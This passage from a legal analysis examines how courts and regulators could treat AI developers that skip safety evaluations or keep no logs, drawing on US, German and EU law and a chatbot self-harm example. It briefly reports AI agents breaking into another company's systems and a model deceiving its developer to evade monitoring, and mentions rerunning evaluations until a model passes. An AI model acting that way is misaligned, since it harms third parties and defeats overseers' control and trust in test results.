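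Such a rule would make companies pay people whom their products did not hurt. Suppose 100,000 people use an untested but harmless solvent, and 500 of them develop a kidney disease that they would have developed anyway. If all 500 could recover damages, the company would pay for illnesses it did not cause. A competitor that had tested its solvent properly, but whose solvent made a few people ill, might pay much less.

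Defending the payment as compensation for being kept uninformed, not for the disease, doesn't explain why the other 99,500 users, who were also kept uninformed, would get nothing. If the wrong is the failure to investigate, a fine would fit it better than damages that depend on who happens to fall ill. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends the traditional requirement against critics and reports that US courts broadly agree on what claimants must prove.

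Wagner's own reform keeps causation as an issue but changes who has to prove it. It has three levels:

- If a manufacturer has not done minimal testing, a court presumes that its product caused the claimant's harm. The claimant must show that the testing was inadequate, that she was exposed to the product in normal or foreseeable use, and that she suffered serious harm that might be linked to it. The manufacturer can still escape by proving that the product is benign, including with tests it runs after she sues.
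- If the manufacturer has done minimal testing, the ordinary rules apply and the claimant must prove causation.
- If it has done comprehensive testing, published the results and found a low risk, it is immune, even if later research shows that the product is harmful.

The solvent company could therefore test its product late and pay nothing. Wagner concedes that the presumption may still be punitive but defends it. Minimal testing is cheap, and a company that skips it has a good chance of never being caught, so economic theory supports a penalty larger than the harm. Few companies would incur the penalty once the requirements were clear, and manufacturers would have five to ten years to prepare. Wagner also suggests that courts may need to cap damages.

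Wagner admits that, at the second level, a company whose first test gives a worrying result has little legal reason to investigate further, because the claimant will probably still lack enough evidence to win.

The reform fits AI less well at the other two levels. Under Wagner's presumption, the chatbot company would have to prove that its replies had not led the user to injure herself. No experiment can show what one depressed person would have done on one night if a chatbot had answered differently, so the company would lose almost every such case. A presumption limited to what the skipped evaluation would have revealed, and what the company would have done about it, would avoid this problem. Immunity would be too generous, since a model that passes its tests may still be unsafe in ordinary use.

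### Deleted files and Rule 37(e)

American lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence spoliation. One remedy is an adverse inference, which lets jurors assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it.

In federal courts, a 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronically stored information, which includes nearly everything an AI developer has, even old versions of its models. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists three things a judge must find before imposing a sanction: the information should have been preserved because litigation was expected or under way, the party did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and it cannot be restored or replaced through further disclosure.

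The rule, reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, then sets two levels of response. If the loss has damaged the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the lawyers tell the jury what happened. The judge can instruct jurors that they may or must presume the information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

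*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for mere negligence before the rule was amended. The amendment ended this for electronic information but did not change the law on physical objects. In those courts, a company that carelessly scrapped a broken forklift could face an inference that it would not face for carelessly deleting a model. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a judge cannot avoid the limit by relying on state law or a court's general powers.

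This rule poses little risk to a developer with a short retention period. Suppose the chatbot company automatically deletes its logs after 30 days and first hears of the user's injury on day 40. It had no reason to expect her lawsuit when it deleted the logs, so it probably had no duty to keep them. She might argue that the company should have anticipated a claim because its own software flagged her messages as dangerous on the night of the injury. After it receives her lawyer's letter, the company must stop the automatic deletion and keep a copy of the model.

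### *Valcin* and the missing surgical note

The Florida Supreme Court went further in a hospital case. Gregoria Valcin nearly died from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy a year and a half after an operation to sterilise her. Surgeons normally write a detailed account of each operation, but Valcin's file had no adequate one, so her medical expert could not say whether the surgeon had been careless.

A lower court had ruled that the hospital would automatically lose if it or its doctor had deliberately failed to make or keep the note. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), reproduced in Trellis' *Citation of Court Cases and Exhibits for Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), because a defendant must have a chance to answer. It approved a rebuttable presumption for records that are missing or inadequate through negligence. If Valcin first showed that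 the missing note hindered her in making her case, the hospital would have to prove that the surgeon had operated with due care.

The court adopted the presumption as a matter of policy, so that hospitals would keep proper notes and patients would not lose because a hospital hadn't. It acknowledged that a missing note, however suspicious, does not by itself support a logical inference that the surgeon operated carelessly, since a careful surgeon may be bad at paperwork. The court also made the presumption strong. The surgeon could have defeated a presumption that disappears once the defendant offers evidence, like California's for res ipsa loquitur, just by testifying from memory.

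Florida courts have disagreed about using the presumption outside medicine. In *American Hospitality Management, etc. v. Hettiger, III* (Farmer, 2005), a repairman fell from a hotel's ladder, and the hotel destroyed the ladder the same day. The trial judge told jurors to presume that the ladder was defective and had caused the fall. Farmer ordered a new trial because *Valcin* depended partly on hospitals' special duties to patients over their records. At most, the jurors could be allowed to infer negligence.

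Yet the state's standard jury instruction, quoted in vLex's *In re Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases*, shifts the burden of proof to any party that failed to keep a record it had a duty to keep, and it does not mention medicine. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) held that a judge must first ask whether the evidence ever existed, whether the party had a duty to preserve it, and whether it was critical to the other side's case. The duty is hard to establish, since the court also said that the common law imposes no general duty to preserve evidence. A company that never made a log could also argue that the evidence never existed, although *Valcin* covered notes that a surgeon had never properly written.

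### *Keefe* and the noise nobody measured

English judges have dealt with a gap closer to a skipped evaluation. Thomas Keefe cooked in ships' galleys for more than 35 years, over 20 of them for the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company. He blamed the noise for his hearing loss but died before the trial. His widow won £3,180 on appeal, according to *Steam Packet loses compensation battle* (2010).

In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the company had never measured the noise in its ships and had disposed of them before the claim began. The trial judge held that Keefe had not proved that the noise was excessive. The Court of Appeal reversed this because the company had caused the difficulty of proof by breaching its duty to take measurements. Lord Justice Longmore said that in such a case a court should judge "a claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's evidence critically",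 a passage Garnham (2019) quotes in *Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd*.

*Keefe* allows courts to give a claimant's weak evidence more weight, but the claimant still needs some evidence. In *Mackenzie*, an electrician said he had to shout to be heard in an aluminium factory in the 1960s and 1970s. An engineer, relying partly on a 1989 survey of a different factory, thought the noise was unlikely to have regularly exceeded the limit of 90 decibels. The trial judge preferred the engineer's opinion. Garnham applied *Keefe* and found for the electrician, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision later in 2019. *Lost in Time* (2019), a note by Keoghs, a law firm that acts for defendants, welcomed the ruling for preventing an extension of *Keefe*.

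The Court of Appeal returned to the subject in *Alexander Johnstone v Fawcett's Garage (Newbury) Limited* (2025) and again refused to draw the inference the claimant wanted. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) quotes the court's summary of the earlier cases. Judges should consider how closely the breach is connected to the missing evidence, what the other evidence shows, and what further evidence the parties might have produced. If a party fails to produce documents, the other side's evidence may become proof, depending on the explanation for the documents' absence.

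By these criteria, the chatbot user has a good argument on defect if the company had a duty to run the self-harm evaluation. The result would have been evidence of whether the chatbot tended to encourage self-harm, and she already has a transcript in which it did. She has a poor argument on whether the replies caused her injury, because the evaluation would not have shown how her depression might have developed without the chatbot. The company's breach therefore did not make causation harder for her to prove.

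### The German rule for doctors

Section 630h of the German Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Title 8. Service contract and similar contracts*, sets rules for both missing tests and missing records in medical treatment. According to Kern's *Obrácení důkazního břemene při odpovědnosti za újmu způsobenou chybou při ošetření* (2014), parliament enacted it in February 2013, largely following earlier court decisions.

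If a doctor has not recorded an important and medically necessary step, or has not kept the record, the court presumes that the doctor did not take the step. This presumption is narrower than the *Valcin* presumption. It covers only whether the doctor took the step, so the patient must still prove that the omission harmed her.

Under German law, if a doctor makes a gross error of a kind that can generally cause the patient's injury, the court presumes that the error caused the injury unless the doctor proves otherwise. The patient must still prove general causation, but not specific causation. A version of this rule applies to tests. When a doctor wrongly fails to order a scan, the court presumes causation if the scan would probably have shown something that called for treatment and withholding that treatment would have been a gross error.

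A similar rule for AI would stop the three-step calculation for a skipped evaluation from favouring a company that habitually ignores bad results. A German court considers how serious it would have been to ignore the scan, not whether this particular doctor would have ignored it. The chatbot's user would have to show that the evaluation would probably have found the problem, and that releasing the chatbot unchanged would then have been a gross error.

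In *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Medical Liability*, Kvirkvia discusses another German ground for reversing the burden of proof, that the doctor could fully control the risk. This ground would be harder to extend to AI, because developers cannot yet fully control what their models write.

### Which rules reach an AI developer

The four rules would treat a developer's missing logs quite differently.

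| Rule | The developer deleted its logs | The developer never kept logs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 37(e) | Applies if the developer should have expected a lawsuit; a presumption against it requires intent to deprive the claimant of the evidence | Does not apply, because nothing was lost |
| *Valcin* | Could apply if the developer had a duty to keep the logs and the claimant needs them; some Florida judges would confine it to medical records | Could apply on the same conditions, but a court might require proof that the logs once existed |
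| *Keefe* | Allows an inference, depending on the developer's explanation and the other evidence | Allows an inference if the developer breached a duty to measure or record |
| Section 630h | Covers a doctor who loses a record of using AI in treatment, but not the developer | Covers the doctor in the same way |

A developer that keeps nothing is therefore safest where no law requires it to keep anything. Rule 37(e) is of no use against it, and the other rules depend on a duty that chatbot companies often do not have. A statute requiring developers to log certain events would give a regulator something to enforce and would also let claimants argue for a *Valcin* presumption or a *Keefe* inference. European Union law also provides for disclosure orders, but they cannot produce a log that the developer never kept.

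The type of record matters too. The chatbot user has her own transcript, so it would hardly hinder her if the company lost its copy. She would be much worse off if the company deleted the version of the model she talked to, or the record of which safeguards were switched on that night. When an AI agent acts by itself on other people's computers, the log of its actions may be the only evidence of what it did, and the person it harmed will not have a copy.

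The hardest case is a product whose design makes recording impossible, such as a chatbot that runs entirely on the user's phone and sends no data back to the company. The company may have chosen this design to protect people's privacy, and a court should be slow to hold that against it. It is also hard to argue that the lack of a recorder is a defect, because it does not cause the injury. Even Selna did not count the Camry's lack of a failure log against Toyota, though he would not count it in the company's favour either.

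A court has better reason to go further when the company had promised to keep the record. Wagner describes a case against Alcolac, a chemical manufacturer that kept using a piece of equipment for more than two years after its managers had called it a "hundred percent failure". The company had agreed with a state regulator to install monitors on some of its chimneys but never did, so nobody could say which chemicals had reached the neighbours, or in what amounts. Wagner groups the case with *Haft*, the drowning in the unguarded motel pool, as an example of courts relaxing the proof of causation when a defendant's misconduct has hidden the cause. An AI developer that told a regulator it would log its agents' actions, but released them with logging off, would be in much the same position as Alcolac.

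## The European Union's presumptions of defect and causation

The European Union has gone further than American courts in holding companies responsible for gaps in the evidence. Under its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a company may have to prove that its product was not defective if it withholds evidence or if the product breaks certain safety laws. Liability does not depend on fault, so a company can be liable even if it ran every sensible test. Skipping a test is not enough by itself to make a company liable, and whether it triggers a presumption depends mainly on whether a law required the test.

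### Products, harm and dates

The new rules cover products that companies first sell or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Under them, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or on the company's servers, and whether or not the user pays. They exclude only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

The recitals, explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), name AI systems as an example of software. They also exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot company's argument that a harmful reply is only information would look weak, because the same recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers and hold them liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected, harmful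 behaviour.

A chatbot launched in 2025 could come under the new rules later if it is substantially modified, because it would then count as a new product. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Replacing the chatbot's underlying model might qualify.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. The chatbot user's injury qualifies. The directive would not cover someone who lost their savings by following a chatbot's investment advice, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system, or a business whose files an AI agent deleted, so they would need to claim under some other law.

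Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update. Twelve others had drafts, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany has since passed its law on 8 October and published it in the official gazette on 27 October, but that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

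Some countries will therefore probably miss the deadline. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so in those countries she would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as they can, but that law is based on the 1985 directive, which had no disclosure rule and no presumptions.

### When a court can order disclosure

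Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This eases the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe, because showing that a claim is plausible takes much less evidence than proving it. The user's transcript and medical records would probably be enough.

The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It would probably refuse a request for everything the company has written about the model, but a request for the release plan, the results of any self-harm tests and reports of similar incidents would have a good chance of succeeding. The court can order disclosure even when trade secrets are involved, but it must take them into account and can restrict who sees them.

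The company may also have to make its evidence understandable. According to the recitals, disclosure includes documents that the company creates by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, such as a table of every reported conversation in which this version encouraged self-harm. The recitals do not clearly allow a court to make the company run a new test.

Reed Smith points out that in many member states the law does not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers from disclosure. The judge could therefore see an email in which one of those lawyers warned the manager not to cut the evaluation. The court can also order the user to disclose her medical history if the company shows that it needs this to defend itself.

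### How a court comes to presume a defect

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but sets out when a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

| What the claimant must show | What the court presumes | Whether a skipped evaluation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect | No, but concealing the plan that reveals it could be |
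| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this damage | Defect | Only if such a requirement covered the evaluation |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use | Defect | No |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | No |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | No, but it can help to show that a defect is likely |

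The first presumption applies when a company withholds evidence, whether or not its development practice was poor. A company that hands over an embarrassing release plan avoids the presumption, and a company that never ran an evaluation has no results to withhold. The presumption doesn't depend on the company's intent, unlike the severe sanctions in the American Rule 37(e). But Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that routinely deleted its logs before anyone sued may also avoid the presumption.

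For the second presumption, the requirement must be a legally binding product safety rule intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred. MISRA-C and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, so breaking them is not enough, and neither is departing from the company's own release plan. Under EU law, a company that follows a voluntary "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. But it may also meet the requirement in another way, so departing from the standard does not prove a breach of the law.

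A voluntary standard matters more when the law requires good engineering. EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account risk management, verification and validation. If the company in the example had sold its chatbot as a treatment for depression, the chatbot would probably have been a medical device. An expert could then use published standards to argue that releasing it without the self-harm evaluation fell below the state of the art. In that case, poor process could be enough for a court to presume a defect.

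The recitals apply the same presumption to a product that lacks the means to log its operation where the law requires them.

The third presumption resembles the American malfunction doctrine. A glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, the example given in the recitals, is clearly defective. A chatbot that answered a question about the weather by urging the user to hurt herself would be a similar case. A malfunction is less obvious when a chatbot's replies become harmful gradually over a whole night, although the company's written behaviour rules could help to show that one occurred. The user would also have to prove that the malfunction caused her injury, which is the hardest part of the case, before the court presumed the defect.

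### What the AI Act adds, and from when

A claimant would most like to invoke the binding rules on AI development in the AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires risk management, testing before release, checks on training data and automatic logging. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, four months before the new liability rules.

In July 2026 the EU passed an amending regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in other products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). A breach of these rules cannot support a presumption of defect for almost a year for stand-alone systems, and almost 20 months for embedded ones. Claimants can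 still use other safety laws, including the one on medical devices.

The shorter delay will probably make little difference to injured people. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses of stand-alone systems that the postponement affects. Apart from infrastructure, most failures in these fields lead to discrimination or financial loss, which the directive does not cover. Embedded systems, such as those in medical devices and machinery, are more likely to injure someone physically, and they have the longer delay.

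Even after these dates, a court will have to decide which breaches count. The directive refers to a *product* that fails to comply, so a company could object that a missing test is a failure of the company. The claimant would have a good answer, because the AI Act lists testing and risk management among the requirements that high-risk systems themselves must meet. She would find it harder to rely on duties the Act places on the provider, such as running a quality management system, or on a gap in the paperwork that had no bearing on safety.

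None of this helps the chatbot user much, because a chatbot for general conversation is not normally a high-risk system. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety and the like. If the company had built such a model, she could argue that encouraging self-harm in millions of conversations is a systemic risk. The company would reply that lawmakers meant large-scale disasters, not injuries to individual users.

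She might do better with the General Product Safety Regulation, which the recitals name as a source of mandatory requirements. It requires manufacturers to analyse the risks of consumer products before selling them. It is debatable whether the regulation covers a chatbot. The company could also argue that it did analyse the risk of self-harm, since it had planned the evaluation that the manager cut.

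### From a defect to its cause

Causation remains a separate question even when a defect is presumed. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link only if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". In effect, the claimant proves a strong form of general causation, and the court presumes specific causation. Under the recitals, courts should look mainly at similar cases. The directive also creates a public database of final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts. The database may eventually supply such cases, but there will be very few about chatbots at first.

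This step is difficult when the court has presumed the defect because the company withheld evidence, since nobody then knows what the defect is or what damage is typical of it. A court might sensibly infer the defect from what the company withheld. If the company refused to produce its self-harm test results, the natural assumption is that the chatbot had a flaw those results would have revealed. The problem is smaller when the defect is presumed because the product violated a mandatory requirement, as that presumption applies only if the requirement was meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

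Article 10(4) is the most useful provision for a claimant in an AI case who has little mechanism evidence. It applies when, despite disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. One example in the recitals is a causal link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She must argue that the difficulties exist but need not prove them. She then has to show only that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is a likely cause of the damage.

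How much this helps depends on the country. A German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, which takes much more than a 51% probability, so "likely" lowers the standard of proof. In Ireland the ordinary civil standard is already "more likely than not", so the presumption adds almost nothing if "likely" means the same thing. The recitals' phrase "a likely cause" may set a lower standard, since both the chatbot's replies and the user's depression could be likely causes of one injury.

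National versions may also differ. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Member states may not make the directive's rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it, so courts may have to decide whether this wording is valid.

Process evidence has its widest use under Article 10(4), because a court deciding whether a defect is likely can consider the skipped evaluation and even breaches of voluntary standards. The user would want to combine this evidence with incident reports and an expert's count of harmful replies in repeated runs of her conversation. Poor practice alone would rarely be enough, because little research connects particular practices with particular failures.

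To prove causation under the directive, the claimant has to prove only one of the three steps that negligence would require, because the court compares the chatbot with one that lacks the defect. In the earlier invented example, the three steps together had a probability of about 45%. If she has established the defect, and a chatbot without it would be as safe as the repaired one, she only has to prove the last step, that the repair would have prevented her injury, which had a probability of 80%.

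An Irish court would find for her at 80%. A German judge might hesitate at that figure but could still apply the presumption if her difficulty in proving causation qualifies. The company would argue that it doesn't, because the obscure part is her state of mind, not its software. But the recitals also give the link between a drug and the onset of a health condition as an example of a complex causal link. A link between harmful conversations and an injury seems close enough.

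### Rebuttal and the defence of undiscoverable defects

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by running the missing evaluation late or by using the user's medical history to argue that she would have injured herself anyway. The directive does not specify how much evidence a rebuttal requires, so national courts will have to decide.

If the presumptions stand, the company still has several defences. The one for which its testing matters most applies if the company proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so the company's own ignorance of the flaw is irrelevant. The defence fails if a three-week evaluation would have revealed the flaw, but it could succeed if no known test would have found it. The directive thus removes much of what Wagner called "immunity for ignorance", at least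 once the claimant has established a defect.

The relevant knowledge is what was known when the company released the product or while the product remained under its control. A company controls its software for as long as it can supply updates, so it appears that a chatbot company must keep up with new testing methods after launch. In *Bookout*, by contrast, the judge stopped the plaintiffs from using an industry standard published after Toyota built the car. Finland does not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

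### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national fault law. Skipped tests would have mattered much more under it. Article 4 of the proposal would have had courts presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

1. The defendant had breached a duty of care whose direct purpose was to prevent the damage that occurred.
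2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

For systems that were not high-risk, the court would also have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult. The defendant could always have rebutted the presumption.

In the chatbot user's case, Article 4 would have let a court presume that the skipped evaluation caused the harmful replies. She would still have had to prove that the company had a duty to run the evaluation and that the replies led to her injury. This presumption is very close to the narrow one that Calabresi's reasoning supports. Under the Product Liability Directive, fault is irrelevant, so she does not need to link the skipped evaluation to the replies. The directive also makes it easier to prove that the defect caused her injury, which Article 4 would not have done.

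The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament argued over the decision in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

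Kokalari's argument is incomplete, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. A better case for the withdrawal is that most people whom an AI product physically injures can now sue without proving fault, so they have less need for help proving what the fault caused. The proposal would also have left the rest of each claim to 27 national laws, and companies would have had to learn two new liability regimes instead of one.

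Businesses, victims of discrimination and people with purely financial losses lost the most, because the Product Liability Directive leaves them out. National fault law can compensate them, and the presumption would have been available to them. It could also have applied to harm from an AI system that nobody had yet put on the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, but Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the new directive even if the directive had already applied. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has since suggested his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

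## Regulators that act on process without proof of harm

A regulator that enforces a process duty usually doesn't have to prove that the breach injured anyone. It has to show that the company had the duty and broke it, and under some laws that the company was at least careless. A claimant has to prove causation because she is asking the company to pay for her injury, whereas the regulator isn't compensating anyone. The regulator doesn't have to prove general causation either, because lawmakers decided when they wrote the duty that breaking it was dangerous enough to punish.

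American drug law and European data protection law have imposed duties of this kind for years. The new AI laws borrow the idea, but few of them require any particular test.

### Sound drugs that the law treats as adulterated

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker did not follow current good manufacturing practice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, says this does not necessarily mean the drug is defective. Its regulations require companies to test each batch before release, record how they made it, and investigate unexplained results. A company that skips one of these steps has broken the law even if no tablet is defective, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the tablets or stop production.

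The reason is similar to the one behind software standards. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a manufacturer might test only 100 tablets from a batch of two million. If 200 tablets in the batch were contaminated, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 99% of the time.

In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), the FDA objected that when a batch failed a test, a generic drug company sometimes repeated the test until the batch passed. (The company has no connection to Michael Barr, the expert in the Toyota cases.) Judge Alfred Wolin held that the company could not discard a failing result without a proper investigation. He did not need evidence that the drugs had hurt anyone. But he found the regulations vague in places, relied partly on expert evidence about industry practice to interpret them, and did not grant everything the FDA requested. An AI developer could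 also rerun an evaluation until its model passed, and a regulator with similar rules could object on the same ground.

Private individuals cannot easily enforce the FDA's manufacturing rules themselves. In *Rostholder v. Omnicare* (2014), a pharmacist alleged that a company had defrauded public health insurance by billing for drugs it had repackaged in breach of those rules. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the breach did not by itself make the bills false. The court also thought the FDA had its own ways of dealing with such breaches.

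### Proving that security was good enough

In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the personal data of more than six million people appeared online. One of them, identified in court papers as VB, sued for about €510 because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case, C-340/21, on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

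The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires appropriate protection, which can still fail. But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate to the risk, and the Bulgarian judges had to examine what those measures were.

A rule that requires organisations to prove their security was appropriate deals with missing records more simply than the American rules on lost evidence. An organisation that never documented its security will struggle to prove this, whatever its reason for keeping no records. Under a similar rule for AI, one harmful reply would not prove that a developer had tested badly, but the developer would have to show that its testing had been adequate.

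VB still had to prove damage and its cause because she was seeking compensation. Data protection authorities can fine a company for inadequate security without proving either, even if nobody has stolen anything. The fine can be up to €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority does have to establish that the company acted intentionally or negligently, as the Court ruled in the same month in a case about Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company.

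The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can prohibit a practice as "unfair" only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The injury must also be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under this test, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt, but it must show that substantial injury is likely.

The FTC's case against LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, tested both this requirement and the orders the agency can make. LabMD's billing manager had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file containing the personal details of about 9,300 people. A security company found the file in 2008 and later gave it to the FTC. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because the FTC had shown that injury was possible but not that it was likely. The commissioners overruled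 him the next year, partly because they considered the exposure of medical information an injury in itself.

The Eleventh Circuit overturned the FTC's order in 2018 on another ground. It assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but the order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what LabMD had to do or stop doing, so a court could not have judged whether the company had complied. The FTC has since made its data security orders more specific. An order requiring an AI developer to test its models reasonably would have the same weakness, while an order to run a named evaluation before each release would probably be specific enough.

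### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 calculations to train. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. ETO AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), covers a company that fails to comply with its own framework.

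New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

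Colorado has moved away from regulating how developers work. Its original AI Act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that use them. It also required annual impact assessments and risk management programmes. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the legislature dropped the duty of care and the assessments after critics said they would stifle innovation. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mostly requires documents and notices.

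The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presumes a model poses such risks if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| Law | Main process duty | Who has the duty | Maximum penalty | Must anyone have suffered harm? | Can private people sue over a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; report critical incidents | Large developers of frontier models | $1 million per violation | No, but most reportable incidents involve harm | No, apart from whistleblowers |
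| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus file a statement with the state about the company's ownership and contacts | Large developers whose frontier models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California | No |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Describe a system's uses, training data and limits to the businesses that use it; keep records | Developers of systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like; users have other duties | $20,000 per violation | No, but some duties begin only after an unfavourable decision | No, but existing rights remain |
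| EU, AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | The Act gives no right to compensation |

The American frontier laws largely let each company write the rules it must follow. A drug company cannot choose its own manufacturing practice, but an AI developer decides which tests to put in its framework and can change them later. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the RAISE amendment, a company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The laws allow this flexibility partly because nobody has yet written an AI equivalent of the FDA's manufacturing rules. But a violation may show only that a company broke its own promise, which is weaker evidence of danger than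 a breach of an established safety rule.

New York's incident rules depend more on harm than its framework rules do. Of the four types of incident that developers must report, usually within 72 hours, three require death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. California's legislature similarly narrowed some categories of incident in SB 53 to those that cause actual harm while it was writing the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

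The RAISE Act will probably also produce evidence. As in California, large developers must give the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. New York is also setting up an office that can make further rules and may eventually specify practices that companies now choose for themselves.

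Colorado's law requires developers to keep records such as version numbers and lists of changes for at least three years. These records could help show which version of a system made a decision, but the law does not require a developer to test that version. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the company normally gets 60 days to do so, though the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

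EPIC, a privacy group, objects that people cannot sue companies for violating their rights under Colorado's new AI law. They can still sue under older laws, including discrimination and product liability laws, and complying with the new law is not a defence. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

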